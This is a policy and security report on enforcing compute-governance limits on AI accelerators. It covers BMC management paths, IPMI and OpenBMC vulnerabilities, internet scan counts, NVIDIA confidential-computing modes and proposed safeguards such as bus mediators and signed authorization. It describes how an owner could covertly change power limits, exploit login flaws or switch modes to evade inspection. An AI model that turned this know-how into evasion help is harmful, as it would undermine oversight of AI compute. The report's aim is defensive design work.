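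No published work appears to have repeated PMFault on an AI accelerator. NVIDIA's published BMC commands set clock and power limits, not a specific voltage. If a product allowed direct voltage control, Secure Boot might be the most valuable target. Petrie and Aarne describe a physical attack in which a brief voltage disturbance during the signature check lets a device accept unauthorised firmware. Chip designers can defend against it by repeating the check and comparing the results.

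## Who can reach the management path, and how well is it protected?

Most of the changes that would break a rule require only working access to the BMC. Ordinary server security tries to keep outsiders from getting that access, but under a governance rule the party most likely to misuse it may be the owner, who already has the passwords, employs the administrators and controls the building. Published research on BMC security is mostly about outsiders. It is still relevant to governance because the company under inspection may itself be an outsider to the BMC in a rented data centre, and because a dishonest owner could blame outsiders for its own changes if the BMC is badly protected.

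### When the owner is the adversary

Petrie and Aarne distinguish between owners who cheat only in secret (covert adversaries) and owners who break an agreement openly (overt adversaries). Evidence of tampering is enough to deter a covert adversary, but against an overt one the secure enclosure has to disable the accelerator permanently.

A command from the BMC triggers neither defence, and it suits an owner acting in secret better than physical tampering does. Petrie and Aarne expect that a company would involve only a few trusted employees in tampering, for fear of whistleblowers, although Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests, which they cite as a large example of corporate deception, involved dozens. They also expect that the company could tamper with only as many accelerators as it could plausibly report lost. These limits barely apply to a management change, because one administrator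 can send the same Redfish request to thousands of servers and reverse it before an inspection. If a colleague notices a new power limit, it looks like routine work.

An overt owner trying to escape a licensing limit could need to compromise thousands or millions of devices, while stealing data might take only one. If the limit were only a BMC setting, a state could change it across its whole fleet through the management path, which is designed for fleet-wide changes, and wouldn't need experts to find a flaw that worked on every device.

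Companies that train models often rent their accelerators, in which case the cloud provider normally controls the BMC. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta among the companies that rent GPUs from "neoclouds", newer cloud companies that specialise in GPUs. Petrie and Aarne suggest that a domestic regulator could rely on a trusted intermediary, such as a cloud provider, to verify how developers use their accelerators. Any limit the provider set through the BMC would hold only as long as the developer couldn't get into the BMC. Rival states may not have an intermediary that they all trust.

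### A weakness from 2013 that manufacturers can't patch

In 2013, the security researcher Dan Farmer published several flaws in IPMI. The hardest to fix is in the login exchange, where the BMC sends out a value computed from the account's password before the other side has proved its identity. A stranger can collect that value and test password guesses against it on another computer. Because the guesses never reach the BMC, it can't lock the account. A manufacturer can't remove this behaviour without violating the specification. To reduce the risk, an operator can choose a long random password, block access to IPMI or turn it off.

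Academic researchers counted about 100,000 exposed controllers that year and judged roughly 40% of them vulnerable, as HD Moore recalls in *Lights Out*, his talk at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026. Many BMCs also shipped with passwords that anyone could look up. Of the seven popular products Rapid7 (2013) listed, only HP's had a different random password for each unit.

### What the 2026 scans counted

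On 6 May 2026, researchers at Lava scanned the public internet and found 36,872 addresses that responded to IPMI requests. Of these, 24,650 (66.9%) gave out password-derived data before login. BTW Media points out that these figures count addresses, not servers, data centres or break-ins, and that the data only lets someone start guessing passwords. Lava's candidate passwords matched the responses from 6,240 addresses for an empty username and from 2,340 for a named account.

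Two of the machines were modern Supermicro servers at an unnamed GPU provider. Supermicro now gives each new system its own factory password, but the format was predictable enough for Lava to recover both passwords. The researchers did not log in, and they say the provider has since fixed the exposure. In a laboratory test, eight workstation GPUs tried every possible password in HPE's factory format in about 32 seconds. Techzine reports that Supermicro is considering stricter default passwords. According to Lava, HPE sent only an automated acknowledgement.

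Moore co-founded runZero, a company that finds and identifies devices on networks, and its counts cover more kinds of device than Lava's.

| Count | Devices that answered | BMCs | Answered IPMI | Gave out password-derived data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lava, public internet | Not reported | Not reported | 36,872 | 24,650 |
| runZero, public internet, main scan | 126,151 | 83,659 | 40,634 | 24,129 |
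| runZero, public internet, with extra IPMI probes | 125,430 | 82,455 | 50,945 | 23,288 |
| runZero, customers' internal networks | 130,448 | 130,430 | 72,996 | 61,817 |

For the main scan, runZero probed 170,869 addresses from Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices. The devices that answered include serial consoles and power units as well as BMCs. Another 27,796, or 22%, were honeypots, which are decoys set up to attract attackers. Kerner (2026) explains in *Out of band, out of mind* that the count of roughly 51,000 IPMI devices combines Shodan searches with IPMI probes across the whole IPv4 range. Despite their different totals, Lava and runZero both found between 23,000 and 25,000 public addresses giving out password data.

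Moore also estimated what share of devices an attacker could take over without a credential. With only the flaws known before runZero's project, it was 2.0% on the public internet and 8.3% on internal networks. With the new findings, it rose to 22.9% and 29.2%. Much of the remaining gap between public and internal devices may come from the honeypots, which runZero left in the public total. If the number of honeypots was about the same in both public counts, removing them would raise the public share to about 29%.

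In Moore's second *Lights Out* talk, at the DEF CON conference, the increase is from 8% to 21% on the public internet and from 12% to 30% on internal networks. The starting figures are probably higher because they include default and weak passwords.

None of these figures is a count of accelerators, and nobody appears to have published how many AI accelerators are in servers with exposed BMCs. Kerner does report that some of the affected devices contain a million dollars' worth of GPU hardware and accept a web login without a password.

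### The flaws runZero disclosed

The new findings came from 282 firmware versions by 40 vendors and tests on nine physical servers. Moore counts 123 confirmed flaws, 23 of them critical or high in severity, and runZero has drafted 35 advisories for eight vendors. An attacker needs a valid login to exploit most of the flaws, but four chains of flaws in three vendors' software give administrator rights without one. runZero's *Lights Out BMC Research* lists affected products from Supermicro, HPE, Dell, AMI, H3C, Fujitsu and Raritan, as well as OpenBMC.

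Some of the BMCs accept a login whose steps are incomplete or out of order. Others let the sender decide whether to encrypt a message, even after both sides have agreed on encryption. Some firmware contains secret keys that are the same on every unit, and some mishandles message lengths, letting an attacker run code.

The OpenBMC flaws may matter most for AI servers, because NVIDIA, Supermicro, Dell and large cloud companies all use the project's code. On 15 September, the runZero blog post *Lights Out* (todb, 2026) disclosed critical flaws in OpenBMC's IPMI software that let an attacker bypass the login and gain higher privileges. Eight days later, *CVE-2024-38508, an N-day story* (todb, 2026) analysed an already public flaw in Lenovo's controllers that leads to full control of the BMC. According to runZero's *Latest Cisco Integrated Management Controller vulnerabilities*, a separate 2026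 flaw in Cisco's controllers let an unauthenticated attacker change any user's password, including an administrator's.

Even a legitimate low-level account can give more access than its privilege level suggests. Moore found that the firmware on six vendors' BMCs registers commands for changing the host processor's power and thermal limits at the ordinary user level, though the device may enforce a stricter one. Products from 17 of 19 vendors also have a general command for writing to I2C buses, which can reach PCIe devices. If a server's accelerators accept management commands over I2C, that command might bypass the range checks that the BMC applies to a normal request for a new power limit.

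In August, Kerner described the flaws as largely unpatched. runZero advises operators to restrict access to trusted addresses and watch the remaining management connections more closely until fixes arrive.

Finding such flaws is also getting cheaper. Moore's team used 38 billion tokens (the short pieces of text that AI models read and write) in about a month, and only 6% of those went into developing exploits. A large AI company or a state could easily afford the same effort against its own servers.

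### From the BMC to the rest of the server

NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* shows how much an intruder can do after taking over a BMC. The company's offensive-security team reviewed BMC firmware from American Megatrends (AMI), which many server manufacturers use. Without access to the source code, the team found 18 flaws and built nine working exploits. One flaw let an attacker run code before logging in, and the firmware lacked several standard protections that would have made this harder.

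From the BMC, the team opened a command shell on the host without a host password and turned off the host's Secure Boot by rewriting settings in the host's flash memory. NVIDIA's account does not cover GPU settings, but an intruder with full control of a BMC could presumably send a GPU any command that the BMC can. Control of a BMC can also be enough to destroy hardware, as PMFault showed on CPUs. AMI patched the flaws, and NVIDIA issued its own vulnerability notices in parallel so its customers could act sooner.

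A different flaw in AMI's firmware, with the maximum severity score of 10, became the first BMC vulnerability in the US government's catalogue of flaws known to have been exploited. The Hacker News (2025) reported that an attacker could use it to bypass the BMC's login, either over the network or through the host's internal connection to the BMC. AMI released patches on 11 March 2025, according to Greenbone. The catalogue entry, which GCVE's *CVE-2024-54085* reproduces, dates from 25 June and set a 16 July deadline for fixing the flaw. Eclypsium, the firmware-security company that found the flaw, had no definitive evidence of who was exploiting it.

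Attackers had used BMCs before that, though the catalogue had no entry for them. Moore's history includes a ransomware campaign in 2018 and iLOBleed, malware that researchers found in HPE controllers in 2021. iLOBleed could wipe the host's disks, and reinstalling the operating system did not remove it. It also faked firmware upgrades, so an inspector could not have relied on the version number the BMC displayed.

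### Raw commands that bypassed role checks

Operators usually manage BMCs through software that stores the BMC passwords and controls what each employee or customer may do. One example is Ironic, the component of OpenStack, a widely used open-source cloud platform, that prepares physical servers. Only system administrators can send raw IPMI commands through Ironic's direct interface, and Ironic forwards these commands to the BMC without interpreting them.

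In July 2026, OpenStack's *OSSA-2026-025* (2026) disclosed a gap in that restriction. A user with permission to deploy a server could add a raw command to the deployment steps, and so send any command to that server's BMC. Users who could start manual cleaning or servicing with steps of their choice could do the same. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-54423* (2026) rates the flaw's severity at 8.2 out of 10. The patches forbid raw commands in certain provisioning methods, and OpenStack warns that this may break the workflows of clouds that depend on those commands.

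The flaw matters for configuration rules because manufacturers put some accelerator controls, such as Lenovo's GPU power cap, in their own IPMI commands. If an operator managed a Lenovo server with this cap through a vulnerable version of Ironic, a user with permission only to deploy the server might have been able to lift the cap. The patches remove that ability from ordinary users but not from system administrators, who may work for the adversary if the rule is meant for governance.

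### What an isolated management network achieves

Well-run operators can fairly object that much of this record doesn't apply to them, because strangers can't reach their BMCs. Cloudflare keeps its management networks off the internet and makes each one accessible only from within its own data centre. BTW Media recommends a dedicated network behind a firewall, where administrators enter through a virtual private network or a bastion, a guarded machine that all management sessions must pass through. Networks like these are designed to be unreachable from the internet, so internet scans miss them and provide little evidence about the best-run AI clusters.

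Isolation can fail by accident, though. On many servers, the host and the BMC share one physical network port. After a configuration reset, the BMC may pick up an address on whatever network that port is connected to. Kerner quotes Moore as blaming this kind of mistake for most of the public exposure.

Operators may also take less care with a BMC that they think attackers can't reach. runZero recovered the factory passwords of 694 HPE servers still in service at 84 organisations, and only six of those servers were on the public internet.

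GPU clouds have had similar problems. Between April and July 2026, Nanos and colleagues tested 32 clusters from 25 providers. Some providers had left their BMC networks open, which let the testers see information about other customers. Nanos and colleagues consider it bad design to give any customer access to the BMC network. They also found at least one host with an open RShim connection to its BlueField card, although providers use these cards to enforce the separation between customers. Any changes a customer makes to the card's software survive when the provider reinstalls the host.

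A separate network also doesn't protect the connections inside the server. On many BMCs, a program with full control of the host can use the internal link to create a BMC account or install BMC firmware without a BMC password. A customer who rents a whole machine has that control. Moore says bare-metal providers disable one common version of this link for that reason.

| Who | Route to the BMC | Does isolating the network stop them? |
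|---|---|---|
| Stranger on the internet | Public address | Yes, unless someone misconfigures a port |
| Customer who controls the host | Internal link between host and BMC | No, the operator has to disable the link |
| User of management software | Commands sent through software such as Ironic | No, the software needs access to the BMC |
| Compromised card or power supply | Sideband bus | No |
| Owner's administrator | Ordinary login | No |

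An owner designs the management network and decides who may enter it, so isolating the network can't keep the owner out, but it can make covert cheating riskier. If every session passes through one guarded machine, that machine can record every command, and an owner who wanted to hide a change would have to falsify the record or find another way in. Either would probably involve more people and so increase the risk of a whistleblower. The record is useful only if someone other than the owner keeps it. Inspectors would also need to know there is no other way in, because a technician at the server could plug a laptop into the BMC's network port.

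Isolating a BMC also removes an excuse its owner could use for unapproved changes. Petrie and Aarne warn that a company might look for firmware flaws that "offer plausible deniability if detected". An exposed BMC with known flaws would provide that deniability, because the owner could raise a limit and blame an intruder. An agreement could require owners to isolate and patch their BMCs, and hold them responsible for any unapproved change, whoever made it. That would put pressure on an owner who wants to hide a violation, but an owner willing to break the agreement openly could log in through the guarded machine and let it record the command.

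## What do confidential-computing modes already close?

With NVIDIA's confidential mode on, a Hopper or Blackwell GPU exposes much less to the BMC than usual, no matter who is logged in. Isolating the management network, by contrast, only limits who can reach the BMC. The mode is the closest existing example of an accelerator closing its own management paths, although NVIDIA designed it to protect customers' data, not to enforce rules on owners.

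A customer who rents a virtual machine normally has to trust the cloud company, because the hypervisor (the software that divides a server into virtual machines) can read all of the server's memory. Confidential computing removes most of that need for trust. On recent AMD and Intel processors, the hardware encrypts and isolates a confidential virtual machine so that the hypervisor cannot read it. The H100 was the first GPU to support confidential computing, as Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud explain in *Hopper Confidential Computing* (2023), a joint NVIDIA and Microsoft talk. NVIDIA's driver runs inside the confidential virtual machine and agrees on a secret with the GPU's firmware. The two then encrypt the data, commands and kernels they exchange over PCIe. Firewalls in the GPU block the host from most of the GPU's memory and registers.

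### What the BMC and the debug port lose

According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, a GPU in confidential mode closes every management path that could expose a tenant's data and reduces the others to "an anonymous card health-only level of detail". It also disables JTAG, and it turns off the performance counters because their readings of activity inside the chip could reveal what the tenant's program is doing.

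This description is clearer about reading than about writing, because Nertney and Mandakolathur don't list the commands that the GPU still accepts from the BMC. A diagram by Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud shows the sideband bus reaching a security processor inside the GPU with "limited access", and gives a GPU reset as the example, so at least one command still works. The BMC might still be able to cap power too, because a power cap exposes no tenant data and a cloud company has to manage power even when a customer's work is confidential.

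| Path into the GPU | With the mode fully on | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Host access to registers | Nearly all hidden | NVIDIA's description and an outside test |
| Readings over the sideband bus | Anonymous card health only | NVIDIA's description |
| Reset over the sideband bus | Still works | NVIDIA's description |
| Clocks and power limits over the sideband bus | Not stated | None |
| Firmware updates through the BMC | Not stated, but only signed firmware can run | NVIDIA's description |
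| JTAG | Off | NVIDIA's description |
| Performance counters | Off | NVIDIA's description |

### Off, on and devtools

The mode has three settings. "Off" is ordinary operation without any of the extra protections, and "on" activates all of them. "Devtools" leaves the performance counters working so that developers can measure and speed up a program that will later run with the mode on.

NVIDIA's documents are inconsistent about how much protection devtools leaves in place. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, all the encryption stays on and only the counters reopen. NVIDIA's catalogue entry for its mode-management software also lists every security feature as enabled except the blocks on profiling and debugging. But Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud list the protections as off, with the driver merely following the same software paths as in the full mode, as does an NVIDIA blog post about the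 H100. None of these documents makes clear whether JTAG stays off in devtools. A rule requiring "confidential mode" would have to specify the full mode.

An inspector could detect devtools mode, because a GPU started in it reports the mode and fails attestation (NVIDIA, 2025). The GPU will still accept work, though. In full mode, the driver accepts no workload until the user or NVIDIA's attestation software sets a "ready" flag, but in devtools mode that flag is already set.

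Hopper servers also offer Protected PCIe, which gives one virtual machine all eight GPUs and the four switches between them. It encrypts traffic with the host but not traffic over NVLink. Blackwell GPUs can encrypt NVLink too, and Nertney and Mandakolathur describe up to eight of them serving one confidential virtual machine. According to the release notes from the same month, each confidential virtual machine could use only one GPU, a limit that NVIDIA called temporary. Direct transfers between GPUs and network cards, which large clusters use to avoid copying data through the host's memory, were not supported either.

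The slowdown depends on the workload. Nertney (2023), in *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100*, reports no loss in the GPU's calculation speed or in its access to its own memory. Transfer speed between host and GPU fell to about 4 gigabytes a second because the host processor had to encrypt the data. In August 2025, a rule requiring the full mode on every Blackwell GPU would therefore have badly slowed a large training run, which depends on fast connections between chips. Later releases may have removed some of these limits.

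### Who can switch the mode?

According to Nertney, an administrator can change the mode in-band, with a PCIe command from the host, or out-of-band, with a command from the BMC. Either command writes the setting to a small memory chip attached to the GPU, where it persists. The new mode takes effect only after a GPU reset. During the reset, the GPU locks its memory while its firmware erases the memory, the registers and the session keys. The firmware then sets up the firewall and reopens the PCIe connection. Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud add that the erasure happens whichever mode the GPU is leaving or entering.

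NVIDIA can let the operator turn the protection off because the tenant's data is gone by the time the GPU starts in a weaker mode. A governance rule, however, has to cover what the machine does in that mode.

The forced erasure could still help a governance scheme. FlexHEG's FLOP count starts from a power cycle, and an owner who controls the power might cut it too briefly to clear the memory. A reset that erases the memory before the host can access it again would not depend on the owner's timing, but the parties would have to trust NVIDIA's firmware, and the guarantee processor would need proof that the reset had happened.

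Later documents are less consistent about the out-of-band route. Nertney and Mandakolathur's 2025 update omits the sentence about in-band and BMC commands. One passage in NVIDIA's blog post mentions only in-band commands from the host, while another mentions both kinds. Instructions for administrators generally use the host. Lenovo Press' *Implementing NVIDIA Confidential Computing on Lenovo ThinkSystem Servers* has them run an NVIDIA command-line tool on the server. NVIDIA's *Managing the Confidential Computing Mode* shows how to set a cluster-wide default, which is "on" unless changed, and override it for individual machines.

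The public copy of NVIDIA's management code still contains the BMC command that sets the confidential-computing mode to none, production or devtools. This out-of-band switch therefore existed on Hopper. NVIDIA does not seem to have announced its removal, but it is unconfirmed whether a Blackwell GPU accepts the command. An admission scheme should assume that both the in-band and out-of-band routes work.

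Each GPU also has its own setting. In Nertney's example of a four-GPU server, the hypervisor can change the mode of any GPU, so some can be confidential while others are not. An inspector would have to check every GPU in a server, not just one.

### What a GPU's attestation report reveals

During manufacturing, NVIDIA burns a unique private key into each GPU's fuses. After a full reset, the GPU derives a second key from it and uses that key to sign attestation reports. The software that checks a report, called the verifier, requests one by sending the GPU a random number. The GPU includes this number in the report so that nobody can pass off an old report as new. The verifier follows the chain of certificates up to NVIDIA's root certificate and checks with NVIDIA whether any certificate in the chain has been revoked. It then compares the GPU's measurements, which are hashes of firmware and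 settings, with the reference values NVIDIA publishes for each firmware and driver version.

Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud give examples of what the report covers: which of the three modes the GPU is in, the identity of the firmware and driver, the fuses that control debugging, the state of the debug interfaces at start-up, and whether MIG has partitioned the GPU. The start-up state is useful because the fuses alone may not show an authorised debug session.

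Clock speeds and power limits are not among the examples. Comparing hashes would work poorly for them, because an operator may legitimately choose any of hundreds of values. NVIDIA could instead add them to the signed plain-text part of the report, which already holds the MIG setting. Even then, an administrator could change the clock speed after the GPU signed the report.

Changing a GPU's confidential-computing mode requires a reset, which destroys the session keys. If a verifier has an unbroken encrypted session with a GPU it has already attested, the GPU cannot have changed mode since the session began. An inspector could therefore check the mode once per session, but would have to watch the clocks and power limits continuously.

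A report on the GPU may also leave out the security chip beside it, so an inspector would want reports from both. NVIDIA's *Confidential Computing definitions* has fields for an optional second report from the CEC, evidently the Microchip controller that serves as the H100's external root of trust.

A match with NVIDIA's reference values shows that the firmware is a genuine release in the expected state. Like a firmware signature, it doesn't show that the parties to an agreement have approved that release. The parties could add that check, because according to Nertney, users apply their own policy to the result before trusting the GPU. Users can also verify reports locally, without connecting to NVIDIA's services, though they may miss a recent revocation. This could matter to a state that refuses to connect its cluster to an American company.

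### What outside researchers found

*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026), from IBM Research and Ohio State University, is the most detailed independent analysis. In its threat model, the attacker controls the host's firmware, operating system and hypervisor, and can watch or alter the traffic between the processor and the GPU. The attacker can also install GPU firmware and change the GPU's configuration with in-band tools or through the BMC. A data-centre owner has roughly these powers. The analysis excludes denial of service and sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the chip's package to probe the connections inside.

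NVIDIA publishes few technical details, so the researchers had to reconstruct how the system works. They added monitoring code to NVIDIA's open-source drivers, used modified software libraries to observe the closed parts indirectly, and compared the results with NVIDIA's patents. All tests used a single H100 assigned to a confidential virtual machine.

Gu and colleagues tried to read every address in the 16-megabyte space through which a host normally controls the GPU, about 4.2 million reads in all. With confidential mode off, 7.94% of the addresses returned a value other than zero or an error. With it on, only 1,042 did, or 0.02%, and almost all the others returned zero. This is good evidence that the firewall works, although a zero can mean either a hidden register or an unused one. The researchers want NVIDIA to explain what the remaining 1,042 are for. They didn't test writes, so we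 don't know from this result how many registers a host could still write to.

The researchers also examined six routes by which data moves between the virtual machine and the GPU. The GPU and driver encrypted the contents of the driver's commands but left some surrounding information readable in memory shared with the host. A malicious host could use it to follow the GPU's activity, and might be able to repeat, reorder or drop some commands. The time a transfer took could reveal its size. Signals confirming that the GPU had erased freed memory were also unprotected. The researchers could not reach a conclusion about the route used by CUDA programs, which carries the AI workload, because NVIDIA's software is closed. They did not report recovering a tenant's data, and they disclosed all their findings to NVIDIA.

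Their threat model includes the BMC, but none of the experiments tested the sideband bus or JTAG. The only support for the restrictions most relevant to management access is therefore NVIDIA's own claims. The GPU's protection also depends on the confidential virtual machine that controls it, and researchers have repeatedly found flaws in the AMD and Intel technologies used to protect those machines.

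Other kinds of accelerator offer little basis for comparison. Gu and colleagues mention research on confidential computing for intelligence processing units (IPUs) and neural processing units (NPUs), where designers have more freedom to change the hardware. Gu and colleagues do not discuss how those designs handle management connections.

### Why the mode does not bind an owner

Confidential mode works because the tenant and the operator are different parties. The operator switches it on, and the tenant demands an attestation report before sending anything valuable. A company that trains its own models on its own GPUs is both tenant and operator. It can turn the mode off, reset the GPUs and keep working. Attestation would then fail, but that has no effect unless another party requires the report.

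Turning on confidential-computing mode could even make enforcement harder. An interlock on the host link would receive only encrypted kernels, so it could not check their hashes against an approved list. It also could not recognise driver commands that change a clock or power limit, because those are encrypted too. It would therefore miss in-band changes, which it can normally check, as well as those made through the BMC. The mode also turns off the performance counters, so inspectors would lose one source of evidence about how much work the GPU had done.

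A similar conflict arises when a regulator relies on a cloud company to check how its customers use rented accelerators, because confidential mode is designed to keep the company from seeing this use.

The exclusions matter differently under a governance rule. Denial of service is a serious loss for a tenant, but an owner who cuts the power only stops its own training, which does not exceed any ceiling. The owner could also cut the power to withhold attestation reports, however, so an agreement would have to specify what happens when a GPU stops reporting. Physical attack is the bigger gap. NVIDIA's protection covers basic attacks, such as inserting a device into the PCIe connection to record traffic. An H100 does not encrypt its own memory, because NVIDIA considers memory inside the chip's package safe from common tools. But an owner has unlimited time with the hardware and can practise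 on spare GPUs, and a state can hire specialists. To resist such attacks, the GPU would need something like flexHEG's secure enclosure around it.

### What would have to change

Someone other than the GPU's owner would have to control the confidential-computing setting. At present the GPU takes this setting from the host or the BMC, and the owner administers both. The GPU could instead require a signature from an inspectorate before it accepted a weaker mode. A manufacturer might also be able to make the setting permanent, since Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud list "CC enablement/features" among the settings held in fuses. NVIDIA's public documents don't describe a GPU that can start only in the full mode.

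Another approach lets the server's owner turn confidential mode off but makes them lose something by doing so. NVIDIA already supports a commercial version for customers who run another company's model on their own servers. In NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template*, a key service releases the model's decryption key only after attestation succeeds. The virtual machine must match an image whose hash the parties have registered, and it has no remote login or administrator shell. If the owner turns confidential mode off, the service doesn't release the key and the model stays encrypted.

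This works because the owner wants something that another party holds. A company training its own model doesn't depend on anyone in this way, so an agreement would have to create that dependence, for example by making the accelerator stop working unless its licence is regularly renewed.

Neither change would be enough while the BMC might still alter clocks and power limits during a confidential session. The GPU would have to lock those settings during the session, or sign a report of each change and send it to the verifier. The checking device would also need access to what it was checking. It could hold a copy of the session keys, but if it leaked them, the inspectorate would have access to the developer's secrets. Or the check could run inside the confidential virtual machine, as part of an image approved by the parties. Any flaw in the AMD or Intel protection would then threaten the check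 as well as the data.

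## How can an admission scheme close or control each path?

An owner can turn confidential mode off and may be able to change clocks while it is on, so an agreement would need its own controls on the management and debug paths. It could remove a path, or add a mediator that checks each management command before it reaches the accelerator. It could make the accelerator require permission, or replace the server's management controller with one that the parties trust. Alternatively, it could leave a path open and end an accelerator's admission whenever the configuration changes.

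Manufacturers already disconnect debug ports and fuse them off. A DMTF standard lets a device require permission, and Petrie and Aarne have suggested housing the guarantee processor in the management controller. Nobody appears to have proposed a mediator or re-admission specifically for an AI accelerator's management path, so both are hypothetical designs built from existing parts.

| Design | What it stops | What it misses | Cooperation needed | Retrofit? |
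|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disconnect a path or fuse it off | Everything sent over that path | Other paths | Board maker for wires, chip maker for fuses | Wires sometimes, fuses only if the chip maker left that option |
| Mediator on the sideband bus | Forbidden commands on that bus | Host link and debug ports | Board maker, plus the chip maker's command specifications | Possible, with changes to the board |
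| Accelerator firmware that requires a policy signature | Forbidden commands on every path the firmware controls | Full debug access and direct control of the power supply | Chip maker | By firmware update, if the chip can store the keys securely |
| Guarantee processor in the management module | Forbidden commands from the BMC | In-band commands and other devices on the bus | Server maker and operator | Yes, on servers with a plug-in module |
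| Detection followed by re-admission | Further approved use after a change | The change itself, until someone detects it | Chip maker, for trustworthy readings | Yes, if the accelerator already reports the settings |

### Removing a path

Debug ports are the best candidates for removal because an accelerator doesn't need them for normal work. Removal makes faulty chips harder to diagnose, but an agreement could let the manufacturer reopen the port on a faulty chip if that chip never returns to service, as in OpenTitan's design. Operators could also install spares. Petrie and Aarne suggest sealing more accelerators into an enclosure than the workload needs, so that the enclosure keeps working after a few fail, much as solid-state drives hold spare memory. Spares are easier to use in an NVL72 rack, where every GPU connects through switches, than in Google's grid of TPUs, where one dead chip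 disrupts the routing.

The sideband bus is harder to give up because operators need it for cooling and recovery. Ideally, it would carry readings out and no commands in, but cutting a wire can't achieve that because an I2C controller has to send an address before it can read anything. When MCTP runs over SMBus, a request for a temperature is a message that the BMC writes to the GPU, just like a new power limit. A component therefore has to read the messages to tell requests for readings from commands.

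### A mediator on the sideband bus

The mediator would sit inside the secure enclosure, between the accelerator and the opening where the management cable enters. An owner who replaced the BMC or attached another device to the cable outside the enclosure would still have to get commands past the mediator.

Some existing products perform part of this function. Lattice Semiconductor's *Lattice Sentry I2C Filter IP Core* is a ready-made circuit design for a programmable chip. It sits between one bus controller and several other devices and blocks any command not on an allow list. The controller and the devices can operate as if the filter were not there. Lattice also has a version for the newer I3C bus.

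These filters would need substantial changes to work as an accelerator mediator. Lattice's I2C filter lets every read through, which is reasonable for simple devices, but MCTP sends both queries and commands as writes, so the mediator would have to assemble each complete message, find NVIDIA's message type and command number, and then check the payload. It would also have to let the GPU take control of the bus to reply. NVIDIA's full specifications aren't public, so building the mediator would require the company's help or a lot of reverse engineering.

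On boards with their own management controller, the mediator could go on either side of that controller. Between the server's BMC and the controller, it would handle clearly documented Redfish requests, but the parties would have to trust the controller's software. NVIDIA's nsmtool would bypass a filter there because it sends messages to a GPU directly from the controller. Putting the mediator between the controller and the GPUs would avoid this problem but may require one filter per bus.

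Firmware updates take more work to mediate than power limits because the device requests the image in blocks. If the mediator approves one copy of the image and then lets the BMC supply the blocks, the device could receive a different image. A safer mediator would store the whole image, check its hash, and supply the blocks itself.

A mediator can also fail. Intel's *ReleaseNotesCPLD 5.4* describes changes to an SMBus filter in a server's security logic. The logic now resets the bus if the filter hangs for more than three seconds, and resets the filter whenever the BMC resets. If an accelerator reports its temperature every second, the fan controller would miss about three readings during such a hang. That's tolerable if the accelerator can protect itself from overheating in the meantime.

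Encryption is a greater obstacle. If the BMC and GPU encrypt their messages to each other, a mediator between them can't distinguish queries from commands unless it holds the session keys or sets up a separate encrypted session with each side.

### Permission checked by the accelerator

If the accelerator's own firmware checks permission, a command's route matters much less, because the firmware can apply the same rule to messages from the sideband bus, the host link or the driver.

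DMTF's *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Authorization Specification* (2025) provides most of the required mechanism. It became a standard on 8 December 2025, according to DMTF's *All Published Versions of DSP0289*, and an October draft describes the process. Someone stores a public key in the device and attaches a policy stating what the holder of the matching private key may do. When the holder later requests a protected action, the device replies with a challenge, which the holder signs together with the command. The device acts only if the signature is valid and the policy allows the action.

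The draft allows the signer to be either the BMC or a remote user whose messages pass through another component. An inspectorate could therefore sign a command in its own office and have the owner's BMC deliver it. If the BMC altered the command, the signature would no longer match.

*SPDM Authorization* (Krishnamurthy and Phuong, 2025), a talk by engineers from NVIDIA and Microsoft, gives firmware updates as an example of an action that a device could protect. An earlier DMTF presentation, *SPDM Authorization WIP90* (2024), lists reserving certain commands for a list of assigned keys as a use case. The standard leaves the policies to others, so an agreement would still have to specify which accelerator commands need permission.

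It also assumes that the owner should be in charge. DMTF defines the owner as the user or consumer who possesses the device or is its tenant, such as a data-centre administrator or cloud provider. On a new device, anyone can set up a key in an unlocked position, so a policy authority would need to install and lock its key before delivery. Under the draft, nobody else can change a locked key, and the key survives a return to default settings. The draft has no recovery procedure, so an authority that lost its private key could be shut out of every device that relied on that key.

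A locked key wouldn't by itself give the authority a veto. The owner's key might also have permission to change clocks, or to grant that permission to another key. The manufacturer would have to reserve those commands for the authority. The policy fields that DMTF defines in the draft also can't require two signatures on one command.

Engineers from NVIDIA, AMD and Intel contributed to the standard, but it is unclear whether any accelerator supports it yet. Petrie and Aarne expect firmware changes to need substantial help from chip designers because of Secure Boot. Firmware on a proprietary chip would also be harder for outsiders to audit than a small processor built for the purpose.

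### A guarantee processor in the management module

Many newer servers have their BMC on a plug-in card called a Data Center Secure Control Module (DC-SCM), which follows an Open Compute Project standard. An operator can replace the card without replacing the motherboard. The electronics manufacturer Flex sells a DC-SCM with a BMC chip, a separate root of trust and an Infineon security chip (Flex, 2025).

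Petrie and Aarne consider putting the guarantee processor on the DC-SCM. The module would be relatively easy to replace, it already receives information such as power use, and changing it is less likely to affect the accelerator's performance. The NVL72's module is about 10% smaller than the standard size but has the same electrical interfaces.

A management module sits at the head of the path that commands take, so Petrie and Aarne's objection that its readings are easier to falsify matters less if its job is to control those commands. Intel's *LVDS Tunneling Protocol and Interface (LTPI) IP User Guide* (2025) describes the link that carries several slow buses between the module and the main board. The module's BMC usually controls the I2C and SMBus connections to devices on the board. Either end of an I2C bus can drive the wires, so the link can't simply copy the signals and has to record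 and recreate each event. Electronic Design explains that programmable chips often do this work. The same chips might also be able to filter commands.

A third party could start from an existing open hardware design. Antmicro's *Improvements to DC-SCM 2.1 reference platform* (2026) describes one that lets engineers remap the control signals for different servers.

The module could have two chips. The BMC would run the owner's usual software, and the guarantee processor would control the BMC's outgoing buses. Putting all the BMC's software on the guarantee processor would be a mistake because researchers keep finding many flaws in that software. Manufacturers would find the two-chip division familiar, since the DC-SCM standard already calls for a separate root of trust to check the BMC's firmware.

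The owner can unplug a plug-in module and put the old one back. To prevent this, the enclosure would have to cover the slot, or the accelerator would have to reject commands from any module that couldn't prove its identity. The module also can't monitor commands from the host's driver, so an interlock on the host link would have to check them against the same policy.

### Detecting changes instead of blocking them

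An agreement could let the owner change anything but require new admission afterwards. This interferes least with maintenance, and it may be enough when the aim is to verify past use rather than prevent future use.

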